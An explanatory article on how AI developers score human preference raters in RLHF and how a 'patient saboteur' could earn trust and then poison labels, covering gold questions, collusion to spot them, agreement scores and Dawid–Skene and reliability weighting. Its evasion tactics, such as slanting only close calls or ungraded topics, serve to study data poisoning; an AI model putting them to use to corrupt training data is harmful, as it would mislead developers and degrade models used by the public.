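# Trust scores for human feedback raters and the risk of patient saboteurs

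## How human ratings train AI models, and who gives them

A trust score is a number or tier that summarises how well a human rater has worked in the past and affects how much work or influence the rater gets next. Companies that build AI models care about these scores because they train the models partly on people's opinions. A rater, also called an annotator or labeller, reads and judges what a model has written, and training then shifts the model towards what raters liked. If a rater judges badly, whether by accident or on purpose, training can carry some of those bad judgements into the model.

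The method is usually called reinforcement learning from human feedback, or RLHF. It exists because nobody can write down a formula for a good answer. A program can check a sum, but it cannot check whether a letter of condolence strikes the right tone. People can at least compare two letters. According to Lambert's textbook *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, a core reason the method works is that telling a good answer from a bad one is far easier than writing a good one.

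### From two answers to a trained model

The model writes two answers to a prompt, which is a question or instruction like one a user might type. A rater picks the better answer, and the record of that choice is called a preference label. Many interfaces also ask how much better the chosen answer is. Lambert describes a five-point scale with a tie in the middle and an eight-point scale, from Anthropic's early work, that doesn't allow ties. The developers reduced those eight points to A or B before training. The label is relative, so if both answers are wrong, it records only which one the rater judged less wrong.

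The developer then trains a second model, the reward model, to predict the labels. It takes in a prompt and an answer and returns one number, the reward. *Fast-Slow Thinking RM* (2026), a paper on reward-model design, calls it a proxy for human preference. The standard link between rewards and choices is the Bradley–Terry model, which dates from 1952:

P(A preferred to B) = σ(r(A) − r(B)), where σ(t) = 1 / (1 + e^(−t))

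Here r(A) and r(B) are the rewards of the two answers, and σ is the logistic function, which turns any number into a probability between 0 and 1. Suppose the reward model gives answer A a reward of 2 and answer B a reward of 1. The difference is 1, and σ(1) is about 0.73, so the model predicts that raters will choose A about 73 times in 100. If the rewards were equal, it would predict 50 times in 100. Only the difference between the rewards affects the prediction, so rewards of 102 and 101 would also give about 73.

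Training compares each prediction with the label and adjusts the rewards to make that label more probable. In the example, a label for A widens the gap with a strength of 0.27 (1 − 0.73), while a label for B narrows it with a strength of 0.73. A label that contradicts the reward model therefore has almost three times the effect here of one that agrees with it. The formula doesn't account for who gave the label, so a veteran's choice and a newcomer's count the same unless the developer weights them differently or excludes one of them, which are the two uses of a trust score.

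*From Approximation to Emergence* (2026), a book-length theory of deep learning, cautions that the reward reflects whatever criteria the annotators used when they chose, on the examples they saw. If they chose answers for their length or confidence, the reward model will score answers on those qualities too.

In the last step, the main model writes answers to fresh prompts, the reward model scores them, and a reinforcement-learning algorithm makes high-scoring answers more likely. The usual recipe, which *Structure from Strategic Interaction & Uncertainty* (2026) sets out, also penalises the main model for drifting too far from a reference version. No person needs to read these answers. The reward model can grade far more of them than the raters saw, so what it learned from a modest number of labels influences many more answers. The labels matter just as much in direct preference optimisation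 (DPO), which some developers use to adjust the main model directly from the labelled pairs, without a reward model.

### Who the raters are

Some of the data comes from inside the companies. OpenAI's *Update to GPT-5 System Card* (2025) says the training data for GPT-5.2 includes information that users or "human trainers and researchers" provide or generate. Google's *Public Summary of Training Content for General-Purpose AI models* (2026), which covers the Gemini 3 Pro family, mentions datasets that come directly from the company's workforce. Neither company says how much of this data consists of ratings.

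Contractors hired through vendors are more visible. Bianet's *Humans in the machine* (2026) names Mercor, Surge, Outlier, DataAnnotation and Micro1 as brokers that supply coders, lawyers, bankers and journalists to companies such as OpenAI and Meta, at rates that can exceed $150 an hour. Mercor reports that about 30,000 professionals work on its platform each week, according to 凤凰网's Chinese feature *他们的新工作，是教AI取代自己* ("Their new job is teaching AI to replace them", 2026).

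The feature follows a writer under the pseudonym Katya. An AI interviewed her, and the job offer required a background check and monitoring software on her computer. On her first project, she joined several hundred people writing sample questions, ideal answers and long lists of criteria for an ideal answer. On her second, she assessed how well a chatbot had followed instructions in conversations with real users and whether its tone was suitable. Nobody on the first project told her whose model she was training; the managers spoke only of "the client". The secrecy is presumably for commercial reasons, but it also makes it harder for a saboteur to target a particular model.

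Lambert describes a smallish contract as costing the buyer around $500,000 and lasting six weeks, with data arriving in weekly batches. Buyers expect to throw away more of the early batches, while both sides are still working out what the instructions mean.

Crowdworkers take tasks through an online platform, often in small pieces. According to Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Fable 5.1 and Claude Mythos 5.1, the company engages workers through data work platforms for preference selection, safety evaluation and adversarial testing (trying to make the model misbehave). Crowdworkers and vendors' contractors are not clearly distinct groups, and the label "data worker" covers very different jobs. *Ghost Workers in the AI Machine*, a survey of 160 data workers in the United States by the union AWU-CWA and the advocacy group TechEquity, found a median wage of $15 an hour, a tenth of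 the rate in Bianet's headline example.

Some raters are unpaid. ChatGPT has sometimes shown a user two answers and asked which is better, and many chat products have thumbs-up and thumbs-down buttons. Image generators such as Midjourney offer several pictures at once, and Lambert explains that the companies train on the user's choice. Other products may use such clicks only to compare models. Visitors to Arena, a public comparison site, vote between answers from different models or declare a tie, and developers cite the results as evidence of quality. The *Gemma 4 Technical Report*, on a family of Google models, cites them under the heading of human evaluation.

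Trust scores apply mainly to paid raters, because a score requires a history tied to an account. Vendors and platforms that assign and pay for work have that history, while a user who clicks thumbs-up or thumbs-down once a month provides very little data to score.

### What human ratings still decide in 2026

Human raters now share grading with AI judges and automated checks. The most detailed recent account is Microsoft AI's *MAI-Thinking-1* (2026), a technical report on a reasoning model. The company used reinforcement learning to train three specialist versions, one for science and mathematics, one for coding and tool use, and one for helpfulness and safety, then combined them. Software tasks are graded with tests, and the model's patch must make failing tests pass without breaking those that already passed. More than 265,000 of these problems passed the company's checks. Raters do little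 on these tasks beyond reviewing suspected cheating by the model.

The helpfulness and safety training uses human preferences, because no test can settle which answer is better. Its reward model learned only from human preference data supplied by annotators from several vendors. The model departs slightly from the Bradley–Terry formula by taking in several answers side by side, predicting the scores from 1 to 5 that people would give them, and using the predicted probability of a 5 as the reward.

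That reward is one signal among several. AI judges grade the same answers, usually against a rubric (a written list of criteria). Microsoft AI values these judges because it can change their instructions without waiting for new human data. Simple programs check constraints such as "respond in a single paragraph". If a safety judge marks an answer as breaking policy, the answer gets the minimum reward, however high the reward model's score. In an audit, 87.8% of the answers that broke policy had still received 3 or more from the reward model.

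The veto would counter corrupted ratings that favoured plainly unsafe answers, but not those that favoured one permitted answer over another, such as a slanted summary over a fair one. Microsoft AI also evaluates its reward models on held-out preference data and on answers that its annotators have rated, so the same sort of people provide the ratings used to train the models and to test them.

Other developers disclose less. Google DeepMind's *Gemini 3 Pro Model Card* lists human-preference data, along with instruction data and reinforcement-learning data, in post-training, the stage after a model has learned from bulk text. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) describes reinforcement learning in its section on training but does not mention raters. OpenAI's *Public Summary of Training Content for GPT-6 Astra* (2026) gives more detail. It lists interactions from ChatGPT and the coding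 product Codex, synthetic data from other models, and material that OpenAI and its vendors created, some of it with experienced professionals. OpenAI does not say how much of this data, if any, is preference labels. According to Lambert, the balance between human and AI preference data in the latest models is unknown. Several leading developers therefore still use human ratings, but outsiders cannot tell how much those ratings influence the models.

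Automatic checks have taken over many of the tasks with clear right answers, leaving people to rate tone, helpfulness and judgement. The developer has no answer key for these qualities, which makes the raters themselves hard to score.

People now also write the criteria for judging answers. AI companies have paid professionals billions of dollars in total to describe what good work in their field looks like, 凤凰网 reports. Someone who writes a rubric can affect every answer that a judge grades against it, while labelling a pair of answers affects one comparison.

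### Four kinds of bad rater

A label that most people would disagree with isn't necessarily bad, because labels record judgements and reasonable people judge differently. But some labels are bad by any standard, and it matters a good deal why they are bad.

An unskilled rater wants to do well but may reward the wrong answer on an unfamiliar subject because it sounds more confident. This is probably common, since 87% of workers in the survey by AWU-CWA and TechEquity said they regularly got tasks they weren't adequately trained for.

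The careless rater could judge well but doesn't take the time. Sometimes the employer is to blame. More than half of the surveyed workers who had an estimated time for each task felt it was often too short to do the task accurately. A skilled rater in a hurry can produce the same labels as a lazy one.

A third kind of rater cheats to earn as much money as possible for as little work as possible. They may click at random, or paste the question into a chatbot and copy its answer. They don't care what the model learns, so their false labels appear wherever honest work would be tedious.

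The fourth wants to change the model. This need not involve malice. *A Survey of Reinforcement Learning For Economics* (2026) notes that standard reward learning can create incentives for strategic reporting when preferences differ between groups. A rater who thinks the others are too lenient might, for instance, exaggerate to offset their ratings. In the extreme case, the rater wants the model to promote a product, favour a government or carry a hidden flaw. Such a rater can choose where to lie, and giving ninety-nine honest labels and one false one on the subject that matters to them would look like excellent work.

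A track record is a reasonable guide to the first two kinds of rater, since skill and habits tend to persist from one week to the next. It can also deter the rater who cheats, because honest work becomes the easiest way to get paid once the checks are strict enough. The rater who wants to change the model responds differently, treating honest work as a way to gain access.

A patient saboteur is a rater of this fourth kind who labels honestly to gain trust and then gives deliberately harmful labels. This switch is called the defection. Before it, the rater's record contains nothing false. The labels are good, the developer benefits from them, and the rater has earned the score in the ordinary sense.

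In a hypothetical pool of 1,000 raters, 600 are honest and able, 399 are unskilled, careless or cheating, and one is a patient saboteur. A screen that removes all 399 makes the labels much better, but the saboteur remains with a top score and is now one of 601 raters instead of one of 1,000. Evidence shifts the odds between two explanations only if it is more likely under one than the other. An honest expert and a patient saboteur would produce the same record, so the screen cannot distinguish them.

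A good record may not predict good behaviour when a rater has a reason to fake it, but it can still offer some protection against sabotage. Earning one takes months of real work, which may deter most saboteurs, and a rater who turns to sabotage might be caught before doing much damage. Both depend on how the developer measures raters and how much power a high score gives them.

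## How a rater's track record is measured, and how the tests are passed dishonestly

The most common check on paid crowdwork is the gold question, a task whose answer the developer already knows. The developer mixes gold questions in with ordinary tasks and records how many the rater gets right. *Adversarial Attacks on Crowdsourcing Quality Control* (Checco, Bates and Demartini, 2020) describes the default settings on Figure Eight, a popular platform at the time. New workers took a quiz of ten gold questions, then saw pages of ten tasks, with one gold question on each page. To count as trusted, a worker had to answer at least four gold questions and get 70% right.

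### What gold questions can show

If a rater gets 95 of 100 gold questions right, their estimated accuracy is 95%, but luck could have raised or lowered their score. A 95% confidence interval for their true accuracy runs from roughly 89% to 98%. With 19 right out of 20, it would run from about 76% to 99%. Halving the width of the interval takes about four times as many questions.

Gold questions can also catch deliberate harm. Suppose 5% of tasks are hidden gold and a rater gives wrong answers on tasks picked at random. Each wrong answer has a 95% chance of landing on an ordinary task, where there is no known answer to compare it with. The chance that 20 wrong answers all escape is 0.95^20, or about 36%. For 100 wrong answers it is 0.95^100, or about 0.6%. (If the developer tests trusted raters less and cuts their gold to 1%, the chance for 100 wrong answers goes back up to about 37%.)

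A bad label on a gold question doesn't expose the rater, though, because honest raters miss some too. If the rater with the 95% record gives 100 bad labels over 2,000 tasks that include 100 gold questions, about five of the bad labels will fall on gold questions and the score will drop to around 90%. That is still inside the interval for the old record and far above a pass mark of 70%.

Both calculations also assume that gold questions are a random sample of the rater's work. This is reasonable for a careless rater, whose mistakes can fall anywhere, but not for a rater who can recognise gold questions, answer them correctly and label the rest however they like. That rater's 95% describes only their work on gold questions, so their bad labels go undetected no matter how many they give.

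A rater who can't recognise gold questions can still avoid detection by corrupting only tasks on subjects those questions don't cover. If the developer has gold questions on arithmetic, grammar and historical dates but none on a disputed election, a rater can slant every comparison about the election. The share of gold among the tasks they corrupt then falls from 5% to zero, so their chance of corrupting 100 tasks without failing a gold question is 1^100, or 1.

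### How colluding workers can find the gold

More gold questions would help, but they are expensive because experts have to write the answers and the developer pays raters for work that adds nothing new to the dataset. Gold sets therefore stay small. Checco, Bates and Demartini (2018) first pointed out in *All That Glitters Is Gold* that this makes them recognisable.

Their later paper models a job with 2,000 ordinary tasks and 100 gold questions. Three workers see each ordinary task, while the platform gives the same 100 gold questions to everyone who joins. No worker sees the same gold question twice, so a worker acting alone learns little from repetition. A group that pools what it has seen can count how often each task turns up, and the frequent ones are probably gold. In the model, once 50 workers have joined, the group recognises a gold question more than 99.9% of the time.

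Checco and colleagues designed a browser tool to do the counting and tested the method on the logs of two real jobs in which workers had classified political text. They simulated every worker using the tool, answering the flagged questions as before and ignoring the others. In the first job, average accuracy stayed above the 70% pass mark, and workers finished in about a fifth of the original time when gold questions were scarce or few people judged each ordinary task. In the second, larger job, they saved about half their time and lost 4% in accuracy. The method needs many participants, and if only a tenth of the workers had colluded, they would have saved almost no time.

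Real workers used the tool more honestly. In an experiment, 244 people from 46 countries judged whether customers' reviews of shoes and clothes mentioned a problem with size or fit. Some workers saw a flag on every gold question, some saw unreliable flags and some saw none. Workers with perfect flags spent longer on the flagged questions but did not neglect the rest, and their overall accuracy was 87.3%, compared with 79.4% for workers without flags. Unreliable flags made no measurable difference.

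These workers knew that the people who set the task had also supplied the tool, which may have encouraged them to behave. A wrong answer could only save them time. A saboteur with the same flags would know which tasks were safe to corrupt.

The countermeasures gave mixed results. A larger gold set slowed the tool down, but Checco and colleagues estimated that raising the share of gold questions from 4.4% to 12.4% would add 54% to the cost of the labels. Always serving the gold question that workers had seen least made no significant difference. A program could generate new gold questions each time, which would be ideal if they differed enough that the tool couldn't group them, but they take careful design. Replacing the page's text with images would also hinder the tool, but would require rebuilding much of the platform.

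Another countermeasure is to keep the same workers for longer, so that fewer people see each gold question. This makes sense against short-term workers who share notes, but it is less reassuring against a patient saboteur, who wants to stay.

### Why preference labels are harder to score

Preference labels seldom have a right answer, unlike labels for whether a review mentions a problem with size. *Diverging Preferences* (Zhang, Wang and colleagues, 2024) studied two datasets, MultiPref and HelpSteer2, in which three to five people had judged each pair of answers. Leaving aside pairs where everyone was close to indifferent, raters disagreed about which answer was better on 39% of pairs in one dataset and 24% in the other.

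Zhang and colleagues then read samples of the disagreements to find their causes. Length was a factor in 38% of the MultiPref sample and 44% of the HelpSteer2 sample. In one case, two models were asked whether a gold or a silver necklace makes a better gift. One wrote 356 words and the other 53, and a sensible person could prefer either answer. Vague prompts, formatting and taste accounted for many of the other cases. Mistakes in the answers, which some raters might notice and others miss, were a factor in 14% of the MultiPref sample and 24% of the HelpSteer2 sample.

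The developer also can't judge a rater by how well the finished model performs. Training mixes thousands of labels from many people, often with AI-generated data, so nobody can trace a good or bad result back to one person.

Gold questions can still work for preferences if the developer picks pairs on which almost everyone would agree. In *Incentivizing High-Quality Human Annotations with Golden Questions*, Liu, Cai and colleagues (2025) used an existing reward model to select the pairs where its predicted probability was furthest from 50%. Among the 10% of pairs where the model was most confident, its choice matched the human label over 90% of the time on most of the six datasets they tried. They recommend using between a few tens and a hundred such questions and having human experts remove doubtful ones.

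They also argue that gold questions should look like the rest of the work. An experiment with 90 raters compared gold pairs that did so with attention checks common in surveys, such as "Please select the first option". Raters who got every gold pair right were more accurate on ordinary pairs than those who missed one, and this difference was larger than the one between raters who passed and failed the attention checks. Following an instruction to click the first option takes very little attention, so passing is weak evidence of how well a rater reads two long answers.

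Preference gold always has one plainly better answer, however carefully the developer disguises the format. A lone saboteur can therefore pass without counting repeats, by answering honestly whenever the choice is obvious and saving bad labels for close calls, where there is no gold and a biased choice looks like taste.

Raters who only want the bonus can exploit a pass mark too. If a rater's habits were fixed, the chance of misjudging them would fall exponentially with the number of gold questions. But a rater who knows there is a pass mark can ease off until they are only just above it, where passing depends more on luck. Liu and colleagues proved that in their model the variance of the pass-or-fail result then shrinks only in proportion to 1/√(n log n), where n is the number of gold questions. Going from 25 questions to 100 reduces it by a factor of about 2.4. A saboteur could also stay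 just above the pass mark, but submit harmful labels instead of easing off.

### Agreement, and the honest minority

If the developer has no answer key, it can use the other raters as one. An agreement score records how often a rater's labels match those of other people who judged the same items. Statisticians usually correct it for luck. Cohen's kappa, a common version, is

κ = (observed agreement − agreement expected by chance) / (1 − agreement expected by chance)

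Two raters who agree on 70% of pairs, when coin-flipping would give 50%, have a kappa of 0.2/0.5, or 0.4. On the two datasets that Zhang and colleagues studied, a weighted form of kappa was only 0.27 and 0.39. The method is expensive because more than one person must judge the same pair, and having three people judge every pair triples the price of a label.

The main objection to agreement scores is that they penalize raters who honestly hold unusual views. Suppose raters compare 100 pairs of answers, half of the choices depend on whether the rater likes long or short answers, and most raters like short ones. A careful rater who likes long answers disagrees with the majority on those 50 pairs and agrees on the rest, scoring 50%, about the same as a rater who flips a coin. A saboteur who shares the majority's taste and lies on two pairs scores 98%.

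*ARTICLE* (Dutta, Pandita and colleagues, 2025) gives the example of texts about a war between two countries. If most raters come from one of the countries, a filter based on agreement will throw out the other raters, even on a question as simple as who is winning.

Evidence from real spammers supports the objection. For *Balancing Quality and Variation*, Fleisig, Orlikowski and colleagues (2025) looked for datasets that still included the people the original researchers had identified as spammers. Only two of the 22 candidates were usable: a set of safety judgements by 123 people, 19 of them spammers, and a survey of 207 crowdworkers, 40 of them spammers. They tried to find the spammers with Cohen's kappa and two more elaborate methods, MACE and CrowdTruth. MACE estimates each person's chance of giving the true answer, and CrowdTruth gives disagreement less weight when an item is ambiguous.

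On the survey, no method classified people more accurately than removing nobody. On the safety data, kappa and MACE did slightly better than removing nobody, as long as they removed fewer than a tenth of raters. Most spammers' answers were statistically similar to honest people's. The spammers who stood out tended to repeat a single answer, but someone who always gives the most popular answer can agree with the crowd fairly well. Although CrowdTruth allows for ambiguity, it reduced the variety of opinion fastest.

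Fleisig and colleagues recommend using these scores sparingly and removing fewer than 5% of raters. This protects most of the minority, but it also keeps most of the spammers, who made up 15% and 19% of the raters in two datasets.

Dutta and colleagues propose checking each rater's labels against that rater's other labels. They gave a language model ten of a rater's labels on offensive comments and asked it to predict the rest. If it predicted them badly, they counted the rater as inconsistent. A rater with an unusual but coherent view would pass. After removing the inconsistent raters, they had the model predict what Democrats, Republicans and independents would each find offensive. For Democrats, its F1 score (from 0 to 1) on one dataset was about 0.70, compared with 0.67 after filtering with CrowdTruth. On the other dataset, the scores were 0.62 and 0.45 respectively. The gains for the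 other two groups were similar or somewhat smaller.

The comparison slightly favours their method, because removing raters whose labels a model predicts poorly should make the remaining labels easier for the same model to predict. The method also removed about 30% of raters from one dataset and 45% from the other. Dutta and colleagues concede that it can't reliably distinguish a justified exception from a real inconsistency, and that it needs many labels from each rater.

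A rater in the honest minority who sincerely favours one side on a political topic can produce the same labels as someone secretly working for that side, so any rule that protects the honest rater will also protect the saboteur.

### Asking the same question twice

A simpler way to compare raters with themselves is to show them the same pair again later. *Revisiting LLM Homogeneity Through a Multidimensional Lens* (2026) used this check alongside agreement scores and "catch" items, in which the two responses were identical. Raters who scored the same pairs on a five-point scale agreed only moderately with one another (the correlation was 0.47 on the overall judgement). But when they saw a pair again after a long delay, with the order reversed, their scores never changed by more than one point, so in that study at least, disagreement between raters wasn't a sign of carelessness.

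Preferences can be less stable. In *Memory-Aware Reward Modeling* (2026), ten people compared pairs of chatbot answers and then judged the same pairs again three days later. They favoured the same answer in 51 of 75 cases, or 68%. They repeated their choice 74% of the time when they had first called one answer much better, and 59% when they had called it slightly better. The percentages are rough with so few people, but a developer who expected careful raters to repeat themselves 95% of the time would have failed most of this group.

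*Position* (Ghafouri, Choi and colleagues, 2026) suggests checking raters by repeating about 5% of items, with at least 20 other items before each repeat and 15 to 20 repeats per rater. In the paper's example, this adds $250 to the cost of a $5,000 job.

Some researchers argue that many labels don't reflect a real preference. In one public dataset, the same person scored the reply "Hi there! How can I help you today?" at 10, 50 and 100 out of 100 on different occasions. In another, someone gave the maximum harm score to a request for help overriding a nuclear reactor's safety controls, and zero to nearly the same request worded differently.

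That second dataset comes from *PluriHarms* (Li, Mire and colleagues, 2026), in which 100 people rated the harmfulness of 150 prompts from 0 to 100. Ghafouri and colleagues used it to test whether inconsistent raters change the result. For each rater, they measured how much the scores varied within a theme, such as self-harm or privacy, and divided that by the variation in random groups of the same rater's scores. Raters with a low ratio counted as consistent. The more consistent half gave harm scores about 13 points higher on average than the other half, so the inconsistency didn't cancel out. Ghafouri and colleagues report that removing the inconsistent raters flipped the majority verdict, harmful or not, on 18.6% of prompts.

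The paper's appendix suggests a smaller effect. There, Ghafouri and colleagues repeatedly drew five raters for each prompt and took the majority verdict. Compared with drawing from all raters, drawing only from the more consistent half flipped the verdict on 17 of the 150 prompts (11%), and drawing only from the less consistent half flipped it on 11 (7%). The two add up to 28 prompts, or 18.7%, so the headline figure may combine them. If so, 11% is the better estimate of the effect of removing inconsistent raters.

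Both numbers would probably be lower on ordinary data, because Li and colleagues deliberately included many borderline prompts, where a small shift can change the verdict. The measure of consistency is also debatable, because the prompts within a theme ranged from mild to dangerous. A rater who paid attention to the difference would spread their scores and look less consistent than one who reacted to the topic alone. Ghafouri and colleagues leave open whether filtering by consistency would produce a better reward model, but their result shows that the choice of which raters to trust can change what a model learns to treat as harmful.

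Testing raters for consistency is a poor defence against sabotage. Ghafouri and colleagues note that a rater who misunderstands the instructions in the same way every time will pass. So will one who always prefers the answer that flatters a particular company. Passing is easier for a saboteur, who only has to follow a rule, than for an honest rater, who has to remember an earlier judgement or make it again.

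### Review by senior raters

A developer can also have an expert or senior rater review a sample of someone's labels. This catches things an automatic score would miss, such as a run of odd choices on one subject, but it takes a surprising amount of skilled time, again because honest people disagree. *How Humans Help LLMs* (Liu, Wang and colleagues, 2025) calculates how much time is needed.

Suppose 95% of careful people would choose answer A over answer B. A careful rater and a careful expert will make the same choice about 90% of the time (0.95 × 0.95 + 0.05 × 0.05). Someone who flips a coin will match the expert 50% of the time, and about ten such pairs of answers are enough to tell the two raters apart with a 5% risk of error each way. Now suppose only 60% would choose A. The careful rater will match the expert 52% of the time (0.6 × 0.6 + 0.4 × 0.4) and the coin-flipper 50%, so telling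 them apart with the same risk of error takes nearly 7,000 pairs.

Real datasets contain a mix of easy and close pairs. On three of the four that Liu and colleagues examined, an expert would need to check roughly 100 to 500 labels per rater, and even that assumes the best possible test. If a rater produces 1,000 labels a week and the developer wants a weekly verdict, the expert would have to redo roughly 10% to 50% of the rater's work. Liu and colleagues found that repeated items usually give more information per check, provided that careful raters seldom change their minds. The 68% in *Memory-Aware Reward Modeling* suggests that developers can't assume this.

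Somebody also has to check the expert, because if raters become reviewers by building a good record, a patient saboteur might end up judging other people's labels.

### Time and other behavioural signals

The easiest evidence to collect is a by-product of the work. A platform can log how long each task took, and some employers record much more, as with the monitoring software on Katya's computer. An answer submitted before anyone could have read the question is a bad sign, but less extreme signals are harder to interpret.

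de Langis, Walker and colleagues (2025), in *Tracing How Annotators Think*, blurred the text of 1,000 preference tasks so that raters had to move the mouse over the words to read them. Three people judged each pair. In about half of all trials they went back to something they had already read, most often the answer they went on to choose. Raters who re-read tended to agree more with one another. Those who took longer, or moved back and forth more between the prompt and the answers, tended to agree less, apparently because they were unsure.

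Slow work therefore isn't necessarily better, and a minimum time per task would reward hesitation. It would also be easy to evade. Checco and colleagues point out that a worker can open several tasks at once and let the clock run on all of them. They also note that a quick but honest worker may fail the check.

More detailed records of how raters read would be harder to fake for someone who isn't reading. But a saboteur has to read both answers to choose the worse one on purpose, and may well read them more carefully than an honest rater would.

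## How a track record becomes a weight

After scoring its raters, a developer must decide how to use the scores. If it uses them only for gating, every rater who passes counts equally, and each pair gets the label most of them chose. With weighting, raters with better records count for more. A widely used weighting method in crowdsourcing needs no gold questions, because it estimates the correct labels and the raters' accuracy together.

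### Guessing the labels and the accuracies in turn

The Dawid–Skene method takes its name from Philip Dawid and Allan Skene, who published it in 1979. A developer who knew the right labels could easily measure each rater's accuracy, and one who knew the accuracies could make a good guess at the labels. Usually the developer knows neither, so the method starts with a rough guess and improves it in a loop:

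1. Guess the right label for every item, for instance by majority vote.
2. Treat the guesses as an answer key and estimate each rater's error rates from it.
3. Estimate the labels again, counting raters with low error rates more heavily.
4. Repeat steps 2 and 3 until the estimates stop changing.

Suppose five raters have each judged the same six pairs of answers. Step 1 produces the last column.

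| Pair | Rater 1 | Rater 2 | Rater 3 | Rater 4 | Rater 5 | Majority |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | A | A | B | A | A | A |
| 2 | B | B | A | A | B | B |
| 3 | A | A | A | B | A | A |
| 4 | B | B | B | B | A | B |
| 5 | A | A | A | A | B | A |
| 6 | A | A | B | B | B | B |

Raters 1 and 2 each match the majority on five of the six pairs, so their estimated accuracy in step 2 is 83%. Raters 3, 4 and 5 each match it on four pairs, which gives 67%. Step 3 converts these percentages into each rater's influence.

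If a rater is right with probability p, they will choose A with probability p when A is better and with probability 1 − p when B is better. A vote for A therefore multiplies the odds in favour of A by p/(1 − p). If A and B were equally likely to begin with and the raters make their mistakes independently, the developer can multiply these factors together. Taking logarithms turns the multiplication into addition, so each vote counts for

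weight = ln(p / (1 − p))

and the answer with the larger total wins. An accuracy of 0.5 gives a weight of 0, because a coin flip carries no information. An accuracy of 0.8 gives 1.39, and 0.95 gives 2.94. Below 0.5 the weight is negative, so a vote for A from someone who is usually wrong counts as evidence for B.

In the table, Raters 1 and 2 each have a weight of ln 5, or 1.61, and the other three each have ln 2, or 0.69. On pair 6, the two votes for A add up to 3.22 and the three votes for B to 2.08. The verdict switches to A, which has a 76% probability of being correct. The other five verdicts stay the same.

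The second round measures every rater against these new probabilities. Raters 1 and 2 rise to 93%, Raters 3 and 4 fall to 55%, and Rater 5 falls to 53%. If the loop continues, Raters 1 and 2 approach 100% and the others approach 50%, where their votes have no weight. Raters 1 and 2 then control every verdict because of a small lead on six pairs. Real datasets have far more labels, which makes the estimates steadier, but the loop still amplifies differences between raters.

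Raters 1 and 2 also gave identical answers throughout. The method assumes that raters err independently, so it would treat this agreement as a sign of accuracy even if both accounts belonged to one person.

Miao, Li and colleagues (2018) give the full method for two-way labels in *Attack under Disguise*, a paper about how to defeat it. The method estimates two accuracies for each rater, one for items where A is correct and one for items where B is correct. Suppose a rater who favors A is right 90% of the time when A is correct but only 50% when B is correct. Their vote for A multiplies the odds of A by just 1.8 (0.9/0.5), while their vote for B multiplies the odds of B by 5 (0.5/0.1).

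### How many people one good record can outvote

One rater trusted at 95% outvotes two raters trusted at 80%, because a weight of 2.94 is more than their combined 2.77 (1.39 each). Even so, the method would give the 95% rater's answer only a 54% chance of being right. Three raters at 80% have a combined weight of 4.16 and outvote the 95% rater. A rater at 60%, barely better than chance, has a weight of only 0.41, so the 95% rater outvotes seven of them.

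A patient saboteur would be earning this influence. A majority vote gives them one vote however good their record. But under log-odds weighting, raising their accuracy from 80% to 95% more than doubles their influence, and going from 95% to 99% raises it by over half, to a weight of 4.60. If they then lie, each lie moves the odds as far towards the wrong answer as an honest vote would have moved them towards the right one.

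### Reliability weights in preference training

Weighted votes require several people to judge the same pair. Few public preference datasets include multiple judgments per pair, as Huang, Zong and colleagues (2026) point out in *Reliability-Aware LLM Alignment from Inconsistent Human Feedback*. When a pair has only one label, the developer needs something else to compare that label with.

Cao, Xu and colleagues (2025), in *RE-PO*, use the model in training as the second opinion. Their method gives each rater a reliability η, the probability that a label from that rater is correct. The model supplies its own probability p that the chosen answer really is better. The confidence in the label is then

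w = pη / (pη + (1 − p)(1 − η))

In log-odds, this is the same weighted vote as before, now between the model and the rater. Training pushes the model towards the chosen answer with strength w and towards the rejected answer with strength 1 − w. The rater's new reliability is the average w across their labels, and the loop repeats.

Suppose the model gives the chosen answer only a 5% chance of being better. If the label came from a rater with a reliability of 90%, w is 0.32, so training pushes mostly against the label. If a better track record raises the rater's reliability to 99%, w is 0.84, and training pushes mostly toward the label despite the model's estimate.

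Cao and colleagues added RE-PO to four methods of training directly on preferences, including DPO, and tested each on two small open models, Mistral-7B and Llama-3-8B. They scored the results on AlpacaEval 2, a benchmark in which a language model compares answers with those of a reference model. Win rates, corrected for answer length, rose in all eight comparisons, by between 1.3 and 7 percentage points. The largest gain was for DPO on Mistral-7B, from 28.5% to 35.5%.

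These results are limited evidence about weighting people, because the datasets didn't identify the raters. Cao and colleagues treated all the labels as the work of one virtual rater, so the gains came from discounting suspicious labels. They gave real people separate reliabilities only on MultiPref, which has 227 raters and is one of the two datasets that Zhang and colleagues examined for disagreement. On MultiPref, the win rate rose from 28.8% to 31.8% for Mistral-7B and from 36.7% to 41.1% for Llama-3-8B. Most raters had a reliability close to 1, and a minority scored clearly lower.

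The bad raters that Cao and colleagues added were all simulated and made random errors. In one test, one simulated rater kept the original labels while another's labels were made increasingly noisy, and RE-PO accurately estimated how reliable each rater was. This resembles telling a careful rater from a careless one, which is a different problem from detecting a saboteur who chooses where to lie.

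This is because, in the formula, p is 0.5 and w equals η when the model rates both responses equally, so the rater's reputation alone determines how much the label counts. The rater's new reliability is an average of these w values, so a lie on such a pair doesn't change the score. Cao and colleagues also warn that the method could fail if the model were badly misaligned at the start, because it might assign high confidence to wrong labels.

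### Learning to ignore or reverse a rater

A rater who always lies is as informative as one who always tells the truth, provided the developer knows which is which. Hosseini, Abdolali and colleagues (2026) use this in *Trust, Don't Trust, or Flip*. They add a trust value α for each rater to the Bradley–Terry formula:

P(A preferred to B) = σ(α × (r(A) − r(B)))

With a reward gap of 1 in favor of A, a trust value of 1 gives the usual 73% chance that the rater picks A. A value of 0 gives 50%, so the rater's labels have no effect on the rewards. A value of −1 gives 27%, and training treats the rater's choice of B as evidence for A.

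Training adjusts each rater's trust value, α, along with the rewards. If a rater keeps choosing the option with the higher predicted reward, raising α makes those choices more probable, so α grows. Random choices don't move α consistently in either direction. If a rater keeps choosing the option with the lower predicted reward, α falls below zero.

Hosseini and colleagues tested the method on simulated robots, using programs as raters to compare pairs of movements. In the main tests, three programs were always reliable and a fourth either always reversed the right answer or chose at random. Each program judged different pairs, so the method couldn't rely on a vote. It learned positive trust values for the reliable programs, a negative value for the reversed one and a value near zero for the random one. With a reversed rater on a task of sweeping an object into a target, the robot did almost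 as well as one trained on the true reward, while a standard method that trusted all raters equally failed. On a running task, the new method did better than the other methods but fell short of training on the true reward.

The method needs a reliable majority of raters. If the sign of every reward and every trust value changes, the formula predicts the same labels, so you can't tell from the labels alone which camp is honest. The trust values all start slightly above zero, which favours the larger camp. In tests with five raters, performance stayed poor when raters who gave reversed labels dominated, even with 10,000 comparisons.

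The experiments therefore cover a careless rater and an extremely naive saboteur. A saboteur who lied in 5% of cases would keep a positive trust value, and the lies would be counted as honest judgements. In principle, a saboteur could also lie long enough to earn a negative value and then do harm by telling the truth.
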